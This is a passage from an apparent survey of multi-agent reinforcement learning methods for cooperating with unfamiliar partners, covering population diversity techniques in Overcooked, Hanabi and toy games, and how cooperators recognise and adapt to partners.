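where π* is the existing partner most compatible with π, J_M is the average reward in the third step, and β is the weight on mixed-play.

Suppose B has left its dish on the counter and nobody has taken it. In cross-play, blocking the dishes would improve B's objective. But the same situation now also arises in mixed-play, where B's partner from then on is a copy of itself, so blocking the dishes loses reward. If β is large enough, B learns to keep cooking. It then also cooks with A, which raises their cross-play score to ten, so B no longer looks like a new convention.

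Mixed-play does not remove the real difference between A and C. Two copies of C can do well by travelling anticlockwise from whatever situation the first phase leaves them in, so training does not push C to change direction, and it still collides with A. Some handshakes could survive too. An agent might travel clockwise if its partner returns the signal and anticlockwise if not. Copies of this agent would cooperate in either case, but it would still collide with A.

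The paper tests the weight β in a small game called Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line of five positions, and at each step both must move. They earn a high reward for landing on the same position, while stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. The first agent learned a convention that suited a scripted partner with a bias to the right, so a useful second agent would suit one with a bias to the left:

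| Mixed-play weight β | Self-play | Cross-play with first agent | Cross-play games with a step off the line | With left-biased partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | -0.392 | 16% | 1.128 |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 1.272 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 1.384 |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 1.232 |

Without mixed-play, the second agent had the lowest cross-play score, partly because it sometimes stepped off the line. With β at 0.5, it had a perfect self-play score and did best with the left-biased partner, with whom the first agent had earned only 0.384. A β of 1 was too strong, as the second agent then coordinated perfectly with the first in 24 percent of cross-play games, which suggests it had moved back towards the first agent's convention.

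### Tests with people, and a failure in simulation

The researchers behind *Diverse Conventions* then tested CoMeDi with 25 people in Overcooked's Coordination Ring. They did not train the cooperator as a best response to the population, as fictitious co-play does. Its training combined self-play with imitation of each partner's recorded behaviour. They trained two other cooperators in the same way, one with partners from ADAP and one with partners from cross-play minimisation without mixed-play. These are the average scores with people:

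| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 3.68 |
| Cross-play minimisation without mixed-play | 2.48 |
| ADAP | 2.24 |
| Self-play | 2.08 |

CoMeDi's lead over each of the others was significant (p < 0.001). CoMeDi also outperformed an expert human partner, who averaged 3.25 with the same kind of player, but that difference was only just significant (p = 0.045). The three cooperators trained with populations differed only in how the researchers had made the partners, so the comparison is good evidence that CoMeDi's population produced a better cooperator in this kitchen.

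To see which conventions people used, the researchers trained a classifier to match situations in these games to the eight conventions in the population. It matched about half of the 5,000 situations to one of these conventions with a probability above 50 percent. Of these situations, half matched the first convention, which came from ordinary self-play, and a quarter matched the third. Three of the eight conventions were never the best match. Twenty of the 25 people followed the first convention more often than any other, but nobody followed a single convention throughout. Some of CoMeDi's advantage may therefore come from training on a wider range of situations rather than from knowing a particular person's convention.

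Mixed-play does not always prevent sabotage. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, tested CoMeDi in the Cramped Room kitchen, where its agents earned 220 in self-play and 2 in cross-play. In cross-play, the agents stood in front of the dishes so that their partner could not serve soup. In another game, where players earn rewards for collecting coins of the same colour, the researchers added a square that took points from both players while either stood on it. CoMeDi's agents learned to incur this penalty on purpose in cross-play.

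Lauffer and colleagues' method uses separate agents, called manipulators, to lower cross-play scores. Each new partner trains to earn as much as it can with its manipulator, which learns to steer it towards behaviour that scores badly with the other partners. Since the partner is never rewarded for losing points, training gives it little incentive to sabotage a game. The researchers discard the manipulators after training.

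Partners trained this way earned 240 in Cramped Room in both self-play and cross-play. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that the kitchen has very little genuine diversity, so CoMeDi's low cross-play score had not revealed a new convention. The high cross-play score may partly reflect practice, because their method also trains the partners with each other a little. In a related experiment in the same kitchen, however, a fixed self-play agent that moved clockwise around its partner earned only 4.6 with a partner that the method had steered anticlockwise. Whether two ways of moving are incompatible can thus depend on how well the agents adapt, as well as on the layout.

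### Changing the partner at every turn in Hanabi

Hanabi allows a different answer to sabotage, because players cannot see their own cards. Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, introduced ADVERSITY, which trains a new agent to be incompatible with a given agent, the repulser. It builds on off-belief learning, a method that limits the formation of private codes by controlling how an agent interprets earlier moves. On each of the new agent's turns, training proceeds as follows:

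1. The agent chooses an action from what it has observed in the real game.
2. With probability λ, the algorithm pretends that the repulser made all the earlier moves. It draws a hand that the agent could be holding if that were true, lets the repulser reply to the action, and counts the resulting points as losses.
3. Otherwise, it draws a hand using a fixed model of how an earlier version of the agent plays, lets a copy of the new agent reply, and counts the points as gains.
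4. The real game continues from the action chosen in the first step, and the algorithm makes a new random choice on the next turn.

The agent cannot use a handshake to learn which case applies, because the imagined partner can change every turn and the history of the real game contains no clue. The first version uses a model of random play in the third step. Cui and colleagues train seven versions, lowering λ from 0.25 to 0, so the last ones concentrate on playing well. The final agents are still incompatible with the repulser, because each version interprets moves using a model of the one before it.

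Cui and colleagues compared ADVERSITY with a simplified form of LIPO, which trains in whole games of self-play or cross-play. In one test, the repulser preferred to give hints about rank. The next table shows how agents trained to differ from it scored with four partners, three of which they had not trained with:

| Training method | Repulser (rank hints) | Agent that prefers colour hints | Agent that imitates people | Off-belief agent |
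|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified LIPO | 0.00 | 1.09 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| ADVERSITY | 2.21 | 19.84 | 9.95 | 20.57 |

Both agents scored about 24 in self-play and very little with the repulser. Only the ADVERSITY agent had learned a convention that other partners could use. It consistently used colour hints to mark playable cards, which explains its high score with the agent that preferred such hints.

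The researchers also counted how often an agent played a card it knew to be unplayable. With the four repulsers they used, agents from the simplified version of LIPO did this between 1.1 and 2.4 times per game on average, and ADVERSITY agents at most 0.1 times. An occasional play like this isn't necessarily sabotage, since ordinary off-belief agents made about 0.06 per game when playing with copies of themselves.

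ADVERSITY was less consistent with some repulsers. Agents from separate runs against the rank-hint agent averaged 24.09 when paired with each other, but those trained against the off-belief agent averaged 8.33. The method also takes a lot of computation, which makes it hard to build a large population, and Cui and colleagues intended its agents mainly as test partners. It cannot be used in Overcooked because both cooks see the whole kitchen, so there is no hidden information to reinterpret.

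Teiletche and colleagues also train cooperators with partners that are executable programs rather than neural networks. These programs add very little computation to the cooperator's training.

### Relabelling known partners

In some tasks, a designer can turn one known convention into many others without having to search for them. Symmetry-breaking augmentation, which Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024) describe in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, uses the task's symmetries, which are relabellings of states, observations and actions that leave the task unchanged. In a symmetrical corridor, for example, swapping left and right turns a partner who keeps right into one who keeps left.

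At the start of each training episode, the algorithm draws a partner πⱼ and a symmetry φ at random. It relabels everything the cooperator observes, lets the cooperator choose an action, and translates that action back before carrying it out. The partner plays as usual, but from the cooperator's point of view its convention has changed. Training maximises the average of

J(φ(π), πⱼ)

over all partners and symmetries, where φ(π) is the relabelled cooperator. Relabelling the cooperator has the same effect as applying the reverse relabelling to its partners, and it also works with partners whose observations and actions the designer cannot alter.

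Hammond and colleagues use a two-round version of the lever game with ten levers, in which players see each other's first choice before the second round. Suppose the only training partner pulls the third lever both times. Without augmentation, the cooperator learns to do the same, which scores 2 with this partner but 0 with a stranger who always pulls another lever. With augmentation, the partner appears to use each lever equally often. The cooperator's best policy is then to guess in the first round and copy its partner in the second, for an expected return of 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 with such strangers.

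In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, so swapping them can turn one partner's convention into up to 5! = 120 versions. Augmenting training with these versions raised scores with unfamiliar partners from the same kind of population by up to 17 percent. It also helped with agents trained by other-play, a method that uses the same symmetries to discourage conventions based on arbitrary labels.

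The method helps only if the partners' conventions depend on the labels. Hammond and colleagues propose a test that a designer can run before training the cooperator. For pairs of partners, it measures how much the return changes when one of them is relabelled, and averages the size of the change:

average of |J(π₁, π₂) − J(φ(π₁), π₂)|.

If two partners both pull the left of two equal levers, swapping the labels for one of them reduces the return from 1 to 0. If both always step into a doorway that is safe whichever side the other takes, swapping left and right changes nothing, so augmentation would add no variety.

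The designer must also know a relabelling that leaves the task unchanged. Swapping two levers worth 1.00 and 0.95 changes the task, and reversing the direction of travel in a kitchen is a symmetry only if the pots, ingredients and serving counter are in matching places. Even a true symmetry produces only relabelled versions of conventions already in the population. In Hanabi, a symmetry can change which colour a hint names, but it cannot turn a partner who marks playable cards with colour hints into one who uses rank hints, because ranks must be played in order and colours need not be.

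## Adding partners who are not near-optimal

A cook who always goes clockwise around the kitchen and one who goes anticlockwise follow incompatible conventions, but both want to deliver as many soups as possible. Nearly every partner in the populations described so far shares this kind of goal, because it trained on the task's reward. A cooperator trained with them has met many conventions but few, if any, partners with a different goal. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* that people's preferences often differ from the reward written into a game.

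Yu and colleagues give the example of a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where the orders are for soups of three onions or three tomatoes. Each soup earns 20 points, and a soup that mixes the two ingredients earns nothing. Tomato soup cooks in 10 time steps instead of 20, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup is the better choice. When Yu and colleagues built a population by fictitious co-play, every partner learned to make only onion soup. The cooperator did the same, even with a person who was filling a pot with tomatoes, and the onions it added made the soup worthless.

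Someone who dislikes onions may keep using tomatoes whatever the agent does, so this preference isn't a convention in Lewis's sense. It also isn't a mistake or part of another optimal solution. The pair can do well only if the agent adapts.

More random seeds would not help, since nothing in self-play favours tomatoes, but rewarding incompatibility might. Suppose two onion cooks earn 1, two tomato cooks earn 0.8 and a mixed pair earns 0. If the population already has an onion cook, the objective from the last section scores a new tomato cook at 0.8 and a second onion cook at 1 − α, so it favours the tomato cook when α exceeds 0.2.

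But that objective still requires a high self-play return. A cook who only loads onions delivers nothing when paired with a copy of itself, so its objective value is never above zero, even though it would do well with a partner who serves. Early checkpoints do add weak partners, but these are only partway to the solution that their training run eventually finds.

### Hidden-utility self-play

Yu and colleagues' method gives each partner its own reward, which they call a hidden utility. The partner tries to maximise this reward while training with a different agent, the helper, which tries to maximise the task's reward. The goal of training is a Nash equilibrium between the two.

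In principle this can produce a very wide range of partners. Yu and colleagues prove that for any policy that depends only on the current state, some hidden reward makes it part of such an equilibrium. Their proof adds an entropy bonus with weight α. In a one-step task, the hidden reward for action a can then be

R(a) = α log π(a),

where π(a) is the probability with which the partner should choose a. For a person who keeps right in the corridor seven times in ten, keeping right must be worth about 0.85α more than keeping left. The result leaves out people who change their behaviour in response to earlier events, and it doesn't tell a designer which hidden rewards real people have.

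The practical method has four steps:

1. **Draw a hidden reward.** The reward is a weighted sum of events. In Distant Tomato, for example, picking up a tomato is worth 0, 10 or 20, putting an onion in a pot is worth −10, 0 or 10, and the ordinary reward for a soup either counts or doesn't. The algorithm draws each weight at random.
2. **Train a partner on it.** The partner and its helper learn together. Afterwards, the partner joins the pool.
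3. **Filter the pool.** The algorithm counts how often each event occurs when a partner plays with its helper. Starting from one random partner, it repeatedly adds the one whose counts differ most from those already chosen.
4. **Train the cooperator.** The cooperator meets partners drawn at random from the filtered pool and learns to maximise the task's reward.

In the three kitchens with only onions, the possible weights allow 216 hidden rewards. Yu and colleagues drew 36 and kept 18 of the resulting partners. They added 18 MEP partners trained on the task's reward. The MEP partners are useful because event counts don't distinguish some conventions. For example, two cooks who travel in opposite directions around a loop may pick up the same number of onions.

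Both the filter and the MEP partners seem to matter. With a human proxy in Counter Circuit, the full method scored about 107. A pool of 36 hidden-reward partners with no MEP partners scored 94 or 100, depending on the cooperator's role, and an unfiltered pool of 54 scored 80 or 89. Duplicates may not be the only reason the larger pool did worse, since leaving out the filter also reduced the share of MEP partners from a half to a third.

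The next table compares scores in Distant Tomato with scripted partners and with people. The scripts were not in any training pool:

| Partner | Fictitious co-play | MEP | TrajeDi | Hidden-utility self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script that only puts tomatoes in pots | 15.6 | 20.1 | 23.3 | 277.9 |
| Script that adds tomatoes half the time and otherwise tries to serve | 177.9 | 180.4 | 164.8 | 234.6 |
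| People, agent in first position | 351.3 | 341.9 | 327.1 | 331.6 |
| People, agent in second position | 320.5 | 313.9 | 316.0 | 305.9 |

With the first script, hidden-utility self-play scored more than ten times as much as any other method. When the partners were people, fictitious co-play scored slightly higher than it in both positions, but the differences between methods were small compared with the variation between games.

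The instructions help explain this. Yu and colleagues recruited 60 volunteers, 12 for each of five kitchens, and asked them to score as high as they could. A person with that aim can switch to onions, but the script never does. Still, only the hidden-utility agent ever added tomatoes correctly to a pot that already held some, averaging 1.4 times per game. It also put a wrong ingredient in such pots about half as often as the other agents did.

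Before the scored games, the volunteers played freely with all four agents and ranked them. They preferred the hidden-utility agent in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where MEP ranked higher. The hidden-utility agent also scored highest with people in two of the harder kitchens. It averaged about 157 in Counter Circuit, compared with 136 for MEP, and about 382 in a kitchen with three pots and three recipes, where no other agent exceeded 335.

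The designers' knowledge of the game contributed to these results. They chose which events a hidden reward could include, and in Distant Tomato they gave cooperators extra reward during training for fetching a tomato when a pot contained only tomatoes. This extra reward is useful only to an agent whose partners start tomato soups.

### Generating partners from recorded play

A designer can avoid choosing events by learning the range of partners from records of play. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, do this with a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. An encoder compresses the record of a game into a short list of numbers, z. A decoder then predicts the player's next action from z and the current situation. In its standard form, training maximises

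the average of log p(actions | situations, z) − β × KL(q(z | game), N(0, 1)).

The first term rewards accurate predictions. In the second, q is the encoder's distribution for z and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here penalises distributions far from the standard normal. After training, the designer freezes the decoder and draws a new z from the standard normal distribution to create each new partner for the cooperator. A z between those of two recorded players can produce a partner that combines some of their habits.

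The records can come from simulated agents or from people. A model learns only from the play in its records, so one trained only on reward-maximising agents keeps much of the near-optimal-partner assumption. Records of human play can relax that assumption, but only for behaviour similar to that of the recorded players.

Teiletche and colleagues cite this work and that of Carroll and colleagues as reporting that training with humanlike partners carries over to cooperation with people. However, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* reports that agents trained with generated partners had lower cross-play scores than agents trained by fictitious co-play in four Overcooked kitchens (for example, 142 against 166 in Coordination Ring). Those tests paired agents from separate training runs, so they do not measure which method works better with human partners.

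### Partners written by a language model

PopGen, the 2026 method from Teiletche and colleagues, starts from descriptions in words, such as a cook who specialises in bringing onions to the pot. It needs neither recorded games nor a list of rewarded events.

First, a language model reads a description of the task and proposes ways to play it. It produces about twice as many candidates as needed and gives a probability for each, a prompting trick that encourages less typical answers. A second request merges the candidates into a shorter list of the best ones. To measure variety, the researchers turn each description into a vector of length 1 and average the distance between pairs,

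√(2(1 − eᵢ · eⱼ)),

where eᵢ · eⱼ is the dot product of the two vectors. The distance is 0 for identical vectors and grows as the descriptions differ more in meaning.

PopGen then turns each description into a working partner:

1. A language model writes a Python function that chooses the partner's actions.
2. The function plays several episodes with a fixed scripted teammate.
3. A model that can read images looks at screenshots and records of each episode and decides whether the behaviour matches the description.
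4. If enough episodes match, PopGen keeps the program. Otherwise, another language model, the advisor, diagnoses the problem and the first one revises the code.

In one case, the advisor's feedback helped correct a program that had mixed up north and south. If no version reaches the target, PopGen keeps the best one. In tests with up to five attempts, the share of matching episodes rose from 57 to 66 percent on average, measured from starting positions that the revisions had not used. In Overcooked it rose from 41 to 63 percent. About a third of the episodes still failed to match, so the designer knows less about what is in the population than the written descriptions suggest.

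A language model could instead write a reward for each description, and a partner could learn from that reward, much as in hidden-utility self-play. Teiletche and colleagues tried this with the same descriptions. Only 43 percent of the resulting episodes matched their descriptions, and each partner took about 48 minutes to produce, compared with 8 seconds for a partner written as code. Cooperators trained with the coded partners also scored higher in all four of the study's tasks.

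For the main comparison, the researchers trained cooperators with populations of four PopGen partners. They tested them with 16 scripted partners, four per task, which they had specified in advance without a language model. The next table gives the worst-case score, found by taking each cooperator's lowest score with any of the four partners and averaging over five training runs. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across runs:

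| Task | What the pair must do | PopGen | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendezvous | Meet at one of four landmarks | 1.41 ± 0.89 | 1.40 ± 0.52 (CoMeDi) |
| Foraging | Collect food, some of which takes two to lift | 0.76 ± 0.16 | 0.73 ± 0.08 (fictitious co-play) |
| Predator and prey | Catch rabbits alone or more valuable stags together | 1.33 ± 0.13 | 1.07 ± 0.14 (fictitious co-play) |
| Overcooked | Cook and serve soup in a large room | 31.2 ± 44.6 | 11.2 ± 0.5 (CoMeDi) |

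PopGen has the highest figure in every row, but its lead is clear only in predator and prey. In Overcooked, its standard deviation is larger than its average, and with five runs the standard error is about 20, as large as its lead over CoMeDi.

The scores with individual Overcooked partners vary just as much. Here the figure after ± is the standard error, and pairs can score without serving because this version also rewards intermediate steps:

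| Scripted partner | PopGen | CoMeDi | MEP | Fictitious co-play | Self-play population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only loads onions | 36 ± 18 | 11 ± 0 | 17 ± 4 | 12 ± 0 | 12 ± 0 |
| Loads onions and starts the pot | 341 ± 66 | 81 ± 44 | 113 ± 70 | 150 ± 93 | 242 ± 117 |
| Fetches a dish and serves | 53 ± 29 | 141 ± 18 | 2 ± 2 | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 |
| Waits for the soup, then serves | 53 ± 29 | 112 ± 20 | 2 ± 2 | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 |

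PopGen's cooperator had the highest average score with the partners who load the pot, and CoMeDi's had the highest with the partners who serve. The two who serve were the only ones of the 16 scripted partners with whom PopGen's cooperator did not have the highest average. Across the four partners, PopGen's cooperator averaged 121 and CoMeDi's 86, again with overlapping error bars.

In a further Overcooked experiment, Teiletche and colleagues varied the number of distinct behaviours from one to eight, adding copies to keep the pool at eight partners. With one or two behaviours, every cooperator failed almost completely with at least one scripted partner. With three or more, the worst-case score rose to as much as 39. The variety of language in the descriptions increased up to about four behaviours and then levelled off, perhaps because the kitchen has only a few roles.

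The scripted partners favour this kind of population to some extent. The language models never saw them, but a model asked for ways to play Overcooked is likely to suggest a partner like the cook who "only loads onions". The study included no human partners, and the researchers say a study with people is still needed.

### Limits on perception and movement

Simmons and colleagues restrict what the partner can perceive and do without changing its goal. In their spacecraft task, each partner first learns to land the craft by itself under limits based on research into human reactions. It sees the craft's position and motion with an average delay of 80 to 110 milliseconds, and its key presses take another 60 to 80 milliseconds to have an effect. After each new press it must wait before making another. It also can't detect changes in speed or tilt below thresholds based on measurements of human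 vision.

Each of the 45 partners has its own reaction times and sensitivity. After learning to fly, each partner controls only the side thrusters, and the cooperator learns to run the main engine. The partner's goal is still a good landing, so this method relaxes the assumption of near-optimal skill but not that of a shared goal.

In simulation, the method's cooperator did about as well as those from population-based training and fictitious co-play when paired with partners from procedures that none of them had trained with. It scored 27.5 points more than an agent that had learned together with its partner. With new partners who had the same kinds of limits as those in its training, it scored 20.8 points more than fictitious co-play, but fictitious co-play had not trained with such partners.

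Nobody has yet tested these cooperators with people. Simmons and colleagues plan a study in which 100 participants will play with each type of agent, partly to find out whether the agents rank the same with human partners as with simulated ones.

### Blocking states

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* produces suboptimal partners by penalising them for entering chosen states. In the corridor, a penalty on the left side makes a partner keep right. In a kitchen, a penalty on a convenient square makes a partner take a longer route while still delivering soup. In the simplest form, the partner's reward is

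R − α if it enters a blocked state, and R otherwise.

Most of the experiments use a version that increases the penalty gradually as the partner approaches the blocked state. One network learns to play for many different blocked states and receives the current one as an input. The cooperator trains on the ordinary reward, half the time with a copy of itself and half the time with one of these partners, and never learns which state is blocked.

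Blocking essential states, such as those where a cook picks up a dish, produces partners who can barely do the task. The algorithm therefore estimates ΔV, the value lost by blocking each state, and chooses which state to block with probability proportional to exp(−β × ΔV). It raises β from 0 to 1 during training, so at first it blocks all states almost equally often. By the end, a state is only about 14 percent as likely to be blocked as one whose ΔV is 2 points lower.

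In one task, four agents must each reach a different goal. There are 24 ways to assign the goals, and separate self-play runs usually settle on different ones. Agents from separate runs of this method averaged 957 in cross-play, against 236 for the next best method. In Counter Circuit, the method scored 168 in cross-play, against 107 for fictitious co-play. Its score fell to 38 without the blocked partners, and to 69 when the cooperator trained only with blocked partners and not with copies of itself. Agents in these tests shared a training method, so they may have had more in common than strangers would.

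The study also tested the agents with 40 people in the five standard Overcooked kitchens. The state-blocking agent had the highest average score in every kitchen, as it did with human proxies. Pairs that included it had the fewest collisions per delivery, and people rated it the smoothest to work with. The agent had also learned to predict its partner's actions, and without this prediction its cross-play score in Counter Circuit dropped to 142, so its advantage with people may not come entirely from the blocked partners.

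### Realism and variety

Adding odd partners to the pool can make the cooperator do worse with competent ones, because it trains for the pool's average. Suppose it must choose between a plan that relies on its partner and one in which it does most of the work itself. With a competent partner, the first plan delivers ten soups and the second six. With a partner who does nothing, the first delivers none and the second five. If a share u of the pool does nothing, the plans average 10(1 − u) and 6(1 − u) + 5u soups, so the second is better once u exceeds 4/9. A cooperator that cannot tell its partners apart would then deliver four fewer soups with every competent stranger than it could have.

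Hidden-utility self-play risks adding partners who are not near-optimal. In Distant Tomato, some of its hidden rewards pay ten points for an ingredient that ruins a soup. Few people would want to do that, but the filter looks for unusual event counts and isn't designed to remove partners who do. State blocking provides some direct evidence that adding such partners hurts performance. Cross-play scores in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 119 when blocked states were chosen uniformly, without avoiding the essential ones.

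Teiletche and colleagues measured the trade-off between quality and diversity in written descriptions of behaviour. A language model graded each behaviour from 0 to 5 for realism, relevance and specificity, and the sum was its quality score out of 15. When the generator wrote each behaviour without seeing the others, quality averaged 14.45 and diversity was 0.446. PopGen lowered quality to 12.74 and raised diversity to 0.728. The grades measure how plausible a behaviour sounds to a language model and don't show how often people play that way.

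Simmons and colleagues compared their partners with human play. They had 20 people new to the spacecraft game play ten episodes alone, and measured 22 features of their control, such as how long they held each key. On a scale where two random halves of the human group were 1.19 apart on average, the constrained agents were 4.12 from the people and the unconstrained agents were 7.41. The constrained agents' side-thruster presses were close to human length, but they paused less than people did. Making the partners more humanlike also had not reproduced the differences between people. The average length of a main-engine press had a standard deviation of 171 milliseconds between people and only 49 between constrained agents.

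## How the cooperator learns to recognise and adapt to a partner

The cooperator has to work out during the game which kind of partner it has, so a population that contains every convention strangers might follow can still produce a poor cooperator. Most of the methods described so far train the cooperator to maximise its average return over the population, without telling it which partner it has in each episode. In a one-shot game it cannot find out, so its only safe choice is an action that suits every partner, such as stepping into the doorway. In a longer task, a partner's first choice can reveal what it will do next, which helps if the cooperator sees that choice and has enough time left to use the information.

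### The lever game over ten rounds

Suppose two players play the ten-lever game for ten rounds. They earn a point for each match and see each other's choice after every round. Consider three simple players, who all pick their first lever at random:

- The **stayer** keeps its first lever throughout.
- The **copier** always pulls the lever that its partner pulled in the previous round.
- The **coin-tosser** repeats its choice after a match. After a mismatch, it either copies its partner or stays where it is, with equal probability.

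The table gives the expected number of points for each pair:

| | Stayer | Copier | Coin-tosser |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stayer** | 1.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 |
| **Copier** | 9.1 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| **Coin-tosser** | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

A copier matches a stayer with probability 0.1 in the first round and with certainty in the other nine, so their expected total is 0.1 + 9 = 9.1 points. Two copiers who match in the first round keep matching and earn ten points. If they don't match in the first round, they swap levers every round and never match. Their expected total is therefore 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 points.

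After a mismatch, the coin-tosser has an even chance of matching any of the three players in the next round. It matches a stayer by copying and a copier by staying, and it matches another coin-tosser if exactly one of them moves. The probability of a mismatch in round t is therefore 0.9 × (1/2)^(t−1). Over ten rounds these probabilities add up to about 1.8, so the pair scores about 10 − 1.8 = 8.2 points on average.

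The coin-tosser's rule is a variant of Boutilier's, in which agents choose at random among the optimal actions until they match. If both players chose from all ten levers after each mismatch, they would match only a tenth of the time and score about 4.1 points on average. The coin-tosser does better because it chooses only between the two levers already played.

Two agents that each copy their partner can get stuck, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping aside in the same direction. Hayler and colleagues tested language models on a narrow-tunnel game designed to isolate this tie-breaking problem, which they note has also caused trouble for Waymo's self-driving cars. When choosing one action at a time, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast failed often in seven of the study's nine games.

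An agent with a longer memory can beat the coin-tosser when its partner is a stayer or a copier. It copies its partner in the second round. If the partner stayed, they now match. If the partner moved too, it must be a copier, so the agent stays put from then on. This earns 9.1 with a stayer and 8.2 with a copier. But the strategy does not allow for a partner that also uses it. Two such agents who start with a mismatch both copy, both conclude that the other is a copier, and both stay put on different levers for the rest of the game. Their expected score is 1.0, the same as for two copiers.

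### Memory within an episode

Designers usually freeze the cooperator's weights before it meets strangers, so any adaptation has to come from its memory. In a recurrent network, this memory is the hidden state, a list of numbers that the network updates with each observation. Memory helps even when both cooks see everything because, as *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* points out, a single moment does not reveal the partner's policy.

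An ideal cooperator would update its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(partner i | history) ∝ P(partner i) × the product of πᵢ(aₜ | hₜ) over all steps so far,

where πᵢ(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability that partner i would take the observed action aₜ after history hₜ. Suppose half the partners turn clockwise at a junction nine times in ten, and the other half turn anticlockwise nine times in ten. After one clockwise turn, the cooperator should be 90 percent confident that it has the first kind of partner, and after two it should be nearly 99 percent confident.

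Training rewards any use of memory that raises the average return. A perfect best response would act as if it had done this calculation, although nobody programs the calculation into the network. Sriraman and colleagues encourage it by also training the network that estimates future reward to predict which partner is present.

Recognition is also limited because the formula divides all the probability among the training partners. The cooperator therefore matches a new partner unlike any of them to whichever one fits best, even if the fit is poor.

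Some tasks require more than remembering the partner's last action. In *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021), two players choose among five levers, and neither may reuse a lever until it has pulled all five. One partner repeats the order 2, 4, 3, 5, 1, one of 120 possible orders. The agent observes only the current time step, so it has to infer the order from which of its own choices earned a point.

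Slow recognition does more harm in short episodes. If a cooperator needs 100 steps to identify its partner, that is a quarter of a standard 400-step Overcooked game. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes a study with people that used games of 2,400 steps, or four minutes, partly to compare how well agents adapt within a game. The same delay would take up about 4 percent of a game that long.

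### Average return or worst-case return

A cooperator can have a high average score and still fail completely with a few partners. In a population of nine stayers and one copier, a cooperator that always copies averages (9 × 9.1 + 1.0)/10 = 8.29. This is slightly more than the coin-tosser's 8.2, although the cooperator nearly always fails with the copier. Zhao and colleagues warn that training on the average may lead an agent to exploit easy partners and ignore difficult ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, call an agent's resulting inability to work with some members of its own population "cooperative incompatibility".

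One alternative is to maximise the worst case,

min J(π, πᵢ) over all i.

With nine stayers and one copier, the policy with the highest average score copies first and then uses what it sees. It earns 9.1 with a stayer and 8.2 with the copier, for an average of 9.01. The policy with the highest worst-case score tosses a coin in the second round to choose between copying and staying, then uses what that round revealed from the third round on. It earns 8.65 with either kind of partner, which is 0.45 more than the first policy earns with the copier and 0.45 less than it earns with each of the nine stayers.

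Maximising the worst-case return supports a guarantee. Zhao and colleagues show that if some member of the population behaves almost exactly like a given person, the cooperator's return with that person is at least its worst return with the population, minus a small allowance for the difference. But a single partner with whom no policy can score can make the objective useless. If one cook blocks the serving counter for the whole episode, every policy has a worst-case return of zero, so the objective ranks them all equally.

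MEP, Zhao and colleagues' method, compromises by pairing the cooperator more often with partners it finds difficult. It ranks the n partners by their current return with the cooperator, from 1 for the easiest to n for the hardest, and draws partner i with probability

rank(i)^β / the sum of rank(j)^β over all j.

With β = 0, all partners are equally likely. With five partners and β = 1, the hardest appears in 33 percent of episodes and the easiest in 7 percent. With β = 3, these shares become 56 percent and 0.4 percent, and larger values approach training only with the hardest partner. The ranking changes as the cooperator improves, so a partner it has learned to handle appears less often. Using ranks instead of returns makes training more stable, since a partner with a return near zero could otherwise take up almost every episode.

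Li and colleagues' method, COLE, repeatedly adds a new agent to the population and trains it mainly with the existing members who are hardest to cooperate with. One version measures how well each member cooperates by its average return with the others. Another uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among members of a group. Participants in a study of 130 people preferred the Shapley version to earlier methods on several measures. Because COLE changes the population as well as how training partners are chosen from it, this result doesn't isolate the effect of practising with difficult partners.

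### Choosing among specialists

An adaptive policy may have the highest average return and still be hard to learn through training. The cooperator would have to learn several ways of working, learn to tell partners apart, and match the way it works to the partner. A fixed routine that works tolerably with everyone is easier to learn, and small changes to it may bring no improvement. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* therefore handles these tasks separately. Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe and intend.

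The paper illustrates the problem with a 16-round guessing game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob gains 1 point for a correct guess, loses 1 for a wrong guess and scores 0 if he passes. He then learns the number. If every Alice uses one of the 24 perfect codes, an ideal Bob passes on the first three new signals and works out the fourth by elimination, scoring about 13 points. With a small training pool, a single best-response agent did about as well as the paper's method. As the pool grew, it fell behind because it settled on a fixed way of playing.

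The method has four steps:

1. **Group the partners.** The algorithm measures the similarity of two training pairs, A and B, by their total return after swapping partners, divided by their total return without swapping. If A and B each earn 200 in self-play, and the two mixed pairs earn 20 and 40, their similarity is 60/400 = 0.15. A clustering algorithm uses these scores to group similar pairs and chooses the number of groups.
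2. **Train specialists.** For each group, train a best response to its members alone.
3. **Train predictors.** Each group gets a network that predicts the partner's next larger action, such as picking up an onion from the pile, as if the partner belonged to that group. One further network learns from all the groups together.
4. **Select a specialist.** At each step of a game with a stranger, find the group whose predictions have been closest to those of the general network so far, and let that group's specialist act.

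At the start there is nothing to go on, so the method picks a specialist at random.

The researchers tested the specialists in seven Overcooked kitchens, with ten training partners and ten held-out ones. The specialists matched or beat a single best response in six kitchens when both cooks saw the whole kitchen, and in all seven when each saw only part of it. They performed worse without the grouping or the selection. In Counter Circuit, the researchers varied the number of training partners from 5 to 75. Both methods improved with more partners, but the specialists improved more.

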